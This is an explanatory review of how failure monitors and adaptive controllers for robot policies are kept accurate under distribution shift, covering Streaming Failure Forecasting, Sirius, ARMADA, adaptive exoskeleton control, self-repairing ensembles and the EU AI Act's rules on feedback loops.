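In the recorded robot runs of Jadhav and colleagues, the monitor's ranking had become poor, so a better threshold would not have been enough. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting, also changes how the monitor scores an episode. Before deployment, a small network is trained to predict failure from the robot policy's internal activations. Its hidden layers are then fixed. Each time the policy plans new actions, these layers produce 130 features z, including a constant and the fraction of the time limit used. The score is the weighted sum $\theta^{\top}z$, and the method keeps updating only the weights θ.

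After episode e, the method chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{k\le e}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\big(y_k-\theta^{\top}z_c\big)^2 \;+\; a\,\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2,$$

plus a very small penalty on large weights. The outcome $y_k$ is 1 if episode k failed and 0 if it succeeded. Dividing by $n_k$, the number of scores in the episode, stops long episodes from dominating. The discount ρ was 0.999, so an outcome counts half as much after about 690 further episodes. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values, $\bar{\theta}$.

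Suppose the only feature always equals 1. Ignoring the discount, the new weight is an average of the original weight and the observed failure rate, with the original weight counting as much as *a* episodes. With *a* = 10, the original weight has half the influence after 10 episodes and a tenth after 90. With *a* = 100, it has half the influence after 100 episodes.

The strength of the pull matters most when outcomes are scarce. On real robot runs, removing the pull lowered AUROC by 0.033. Raising a from 10 to 100 cut the method's advantage over a frozen monitor from 0.121 to 0.043. The method stores running sums instead of episodes and computes each score in about 2 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

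### Results on real robots and in simulation

Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action policies on real robot arms. Each monitor started with 15 runs of one task, ten to train it and five to set its threshold. The runs later switched to another task or policy version without warning. The frozen monitor's AUROC was already low on its own task, at 0.62, and fell to 0.536 after a switch.

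| Monitor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Fully reset at the switch and trained on the new runs | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs, every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer refitted after every run | 0.656 |

Refitting took time to help. In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted and frozen monitors both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the refitted monitor reached 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the refitted monitor did worse than the frozen one (0.56 against 0.62) because a few new outcomes added more noise than information.

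An AUROC of 0.656 is still weak. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate catches about 24% of failures at an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 12% at 0.536. The false-alarm rate on the real robots is unknown because five runs are too few to set a threshold for a 10% rate.

These figures use only the scores up to the length of each task's shortest run. Failed episodes often continue until the time limit, so a long episode is probably a failure. Without this cutoff, elapsed time alone would have caught every failure on one simulated set of tasks with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but too late to be useful.

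The task and the weights changed together in 38 of the 40 switches, so either or both could have caused the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.536. The fall also varied between policies, and for one of the four the AUROC was 0.58 both before and after the switch. The runs did not follow any policy through many checkpoints as it improved with practice, so they are only indirect evidence about that kind of shift.

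The simulated tests kept the policy fixed and changed the lighting, objects, camera or mechanical wear. They used LIBERO, a collection of tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

| Simulated tasks | Frozen | Reset when a drift test fires | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
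| LIBERO-Spatial, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another version of the policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |

Refitting beat the frozen monitor on four of the five sets, though on LIBERO-10 the 95% interval for the difference just reached zero. Resetting lowered performance on all five. Even returning only the last layer to its original weights, at exactly the right moment, lowered AUROC by 0.020 to 0.094 compared with continued refitting, so outcomes from earlier conditions were evidently still useful. No monitor was best on every set, and a simple novelty distance that needs no labels reached an AUROC of 0.805 on LIBERO-Goal.

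### When outcomes are wrong or missing

Refitting depends on recording the correct outcome after every episode. In simulation, reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.038. On the real runs, which provided fewer outcomes to learn from, losing half of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.060, about half of the gain from refitting.

Correcting a monitor is harder when it stops the robot, because nobody finds out whether the stopped episode would have succeeded. If every alarm ended the episode, the threshold rule would never register a false alarm. Each success without an alarm would lower the threshold a little further, until the robot stopped in every episode. The last layer would also learn only from episodes in which the monitor raised no alarm.

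An operator can avoid this by letting a random share of episodes with alarms continue under supervision. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this for the last layer, letting half of those episodes continue, and AUROC changed by between −0.019 and +0.006. If continuing is too dangerous, a person has to judge what would have happened, or the system has to test the same state in a simulator.

### Retraining between rounds of deployment

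Refitting the last layer cannot help if the fixed features no longer separate failures from successes. Retraining the whole network can help, but it needs enough data. In two sets of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues retrained monitors on all the labels collected so far. These monitors had AUROCs of 0.660 and 0.672, lower than the 0.705 and 0.719 of monitors that were never updated.

Several robot systems collect data for a while, retrain and deploy again. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes one called Sirius, in which a person watches the robot work and takes over when it seems about to fail. Meanwhile, the next policy trains on the data collected so far. Training gives most weight to the person's corrections and little to the robot's actions just before a takeover. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher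 on real robots than those of earlier methods. Storing 15% of the data worked at least as well as storing all of it.

Such data suit a policy better than a failure monitor. The person rescues the robot, so the recorded episodes end in success and the main sign of danger is the takeover. Liu and colleagues also expect people to intervene at different points as the robot improves. The same state might then lead to a takeover in one round but not in another, which is concept shift in the monitor's labels. According to Jadhav and colleagues, two later systems, Sirius-RM and Sirius-Fleet, also retrain their failure predictors on human interventions.

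*ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which people share control of several robots. Its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA began with more interventions. A falling rate suggests that the policy is improving, but if the robot relies on its own failure detector to ask for help, the rate would also fall if the detector missed more failures. An operator therefore needs to check the success rate too.

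In $\pi^*_{0.6}$: *a VLA That Learns From Experience*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a policy on its own runs and on human corrections. A value function predicts how well an episode will go and estimates whether each action was better or worse than expected. The next policy trains with these estimates. The resulting policies folded laundry in real homes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Jadhav and colleagues point out that the value function is a failure predictor, which the system retrains on deployment outcomes between rounds.

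*Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning on physical machines, notes that updating a policy in rounds lets engineers validate it independently between updates. They can also recalibrate the classifier between updates, using supervised runs of the new checkpoint, and then release the policy and classifier together. Validation runs should stay out of both training sets, since a policy and a classifier trained on the same outcomes may have the same gaps.

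### A controller that keeps learning

Adapting the controller can remove failures at their source, but each correction also changes the states that the classifier has to judge. Lippi compared frozen and adapting networks in a simulation of an exoskeleton joint whose angle x follows

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.15\,x_k^3 + u_k + w_k,$$

where u is the command and w is random noise. A conventional controller first made small movements of up to about 0.3 radians, and a network learned from 150 samples of them. At 0.3 radians, the cubic term is only 0.004, far below the noise, whose standard deviation was 0.025. At 1 radian it is 0.15. The early data therefore contained almost no trace of an effect that mattered greatly when the network later had to assist with larger movements.

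| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learns too slowly | 0.71 |
| With a network that learns too fast | 19.3 |

The frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 runs, and the table covers only the other 36. The comparison therefore makes the frozen network look better than it is, and it doesn't show how well the adapting network handles the 64 excluded runs. An error of 19.3 means the joint was typically about 4.4 radians from where it should have been, close to the simulation's limit of 5.

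Lippi derives a limit on how fast the network may learn:

$$\lambda_{\max}(\Gamma) < \frac{2}{L_{\theta}}.$$

Γ contains the learning rates, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue (the learning rate itself if all parameters share one), and $L_\theta$ is the greatest curvature of the loss. With one parameter and a loss shaped like a parabola, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ΓL. If L = 4, the limit on the learning rate is 0.5. A rate of 0.4 multiplies the error by −0.6, so the update overshoots but the error shrinks, while a rate of 0.6 multiplies the error by −1.4, so it grows.

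The proof also requires the machine to settle much faster than the network learns, and a conventional controller to keep it stable throughout. Computing the curvature during operation is impractical, so Lippi limited the size of each gradient instead. The version that learned too fast had a learning rate of 0.5 and no such limit.

Lippi tried to make better use of the early data with a method that corrects the bias from recording it while another controller is active. After the network was frozen, its error was 0.212, about the same as with no network. A classical adaptive controller had an error of 0.0062, almost as low as the adapting network's, so continued adaptation mattered more than the network did.

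The adapting network learned from one sample at a time. Lippi warns that this makes it forget other parts of the state space, which does little harm in a repeated movement but could matter when the task changes abruptly. Replaying stored experience may help. An engineer could validate the classifier against a fixed checkpoint by freezing the controller periodically or limiting how far it may move from the last validated version.

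### Learning from the ensemble's own actions

Lippi's network could compare the joint's movement with the intended movement, but a controller may have neither such a reference nor an expert to correct it. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for that case, which trains an ensemble and hides a different random set of sensor readings from each member. If one sensor fails, the members that never used it still work. With ten members that each have a 50% chance of using a given sensor, the chance that all ten depend on it is about 0.1%.

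Each member proposes an action $\mu_n$ with a variance $\sigma_n^2$, which is large when the member is uncertain. The system combines the proposals one at a time:

$$k_n = \frac{\bar{\sigma}^2}{\bar{\sigma}^2+\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \bar{\mu} \leftarrow \bar{\mu} + k_n(\mu_n-\bar{\mu}).$$

If the combined variance so far is 1, a confident member with a variance of 0.25 moves the action 80% of the way to its own proposal, while an uncertain member with a variance of 4 moves it only 20%. The final combined action then becomes the training label for every member, with slightly more weight on the uncertain ones, and the members update after every step.

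In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost its ability to walk when a joint sensor's reading shifted by 0.1. Ensembles whose members used 50% or 70% of the readings recovered nearly all their original performance within 100 episodes. An ensemble whose members used every reading did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. When a sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial. All the evidence comes from simulation, and the shifted-sensor test used three random seeds per ensemble.

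The method relies on some ensemble members still being right and confident. A broken sensor leaves part of the ensemble unaffected, but a controller that enters unfamiliar states may have no reliable members. Training would then pull all of them towards the same mistake. It would also make them agree more, so a monitor based on their disagreement would report less risk. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested shifts that depend on the controller's own actions, the kind an improving policy causes. Jadhav and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that adapted to unlabelled data over long periods often ended up worse than networks that never adapted.

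### Separate corrections for recurring shifts

Adaptation can also damage skills that the controller already has. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, left the original controller unchanged and added a separate correction for each known kind of shift c:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t^{(c)}.$$

A fixed image network compares recent camera images with examples of normal conditions and of each known shift. If conditions look normal, the system adds no correction. Each correction is trained on pairs of better and worse actions recorded under its shift.

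The main test used a simulated two-legged walker whose torso became three or five times heavier. A detector separated normal conditions from shifted ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even for torso masses not used to set it up. Improving the walker's actions was much harder, and the corrections raised the average total reward by only 5 to 8 points, from about 26. This gain was statistically clear and persisted when the same shift returned. But the heavier walker still did very badly compared with a controller of the same design that scored more than 930 under mild changes in friction or damping.

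The separate corrections at least avoided forgetting, since the changes in reward in normal conditions were small and not statistically significant. Fine-tuning the controller on the shift lowered that reward by 20 points at the first encounter and by 50 at the second. A single correction applied everywhere lowered it by 410.

Identifying the kind of shift was also difficult. Eight detection methods had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67 at distinguishing known torso masses from new ones, so a person had to define the groups. With weaker joint actuation, the correction lowered the reward by 17 points from 65, although the drop was just short of statistical significance. In training, that correction had chosen the better of two recorded actions 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the heavier torso. Rewards under the weaker actuation ranged from about 15 to 90, so Zhao concludes that many of the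 "better" actions came from lucky episodes. A correction that looks accurate on recorded data therefore still needs to be tested while controlling the machine.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses some of these feedback problems. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust.

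The article also requires developers of systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A monitor that learns only from the episodes it allowed to continue would arguably have such a loop, as would an ensemble that trains on its own combined actions. The article sets no numerical error rate and prescribes no method of correction.

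These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.
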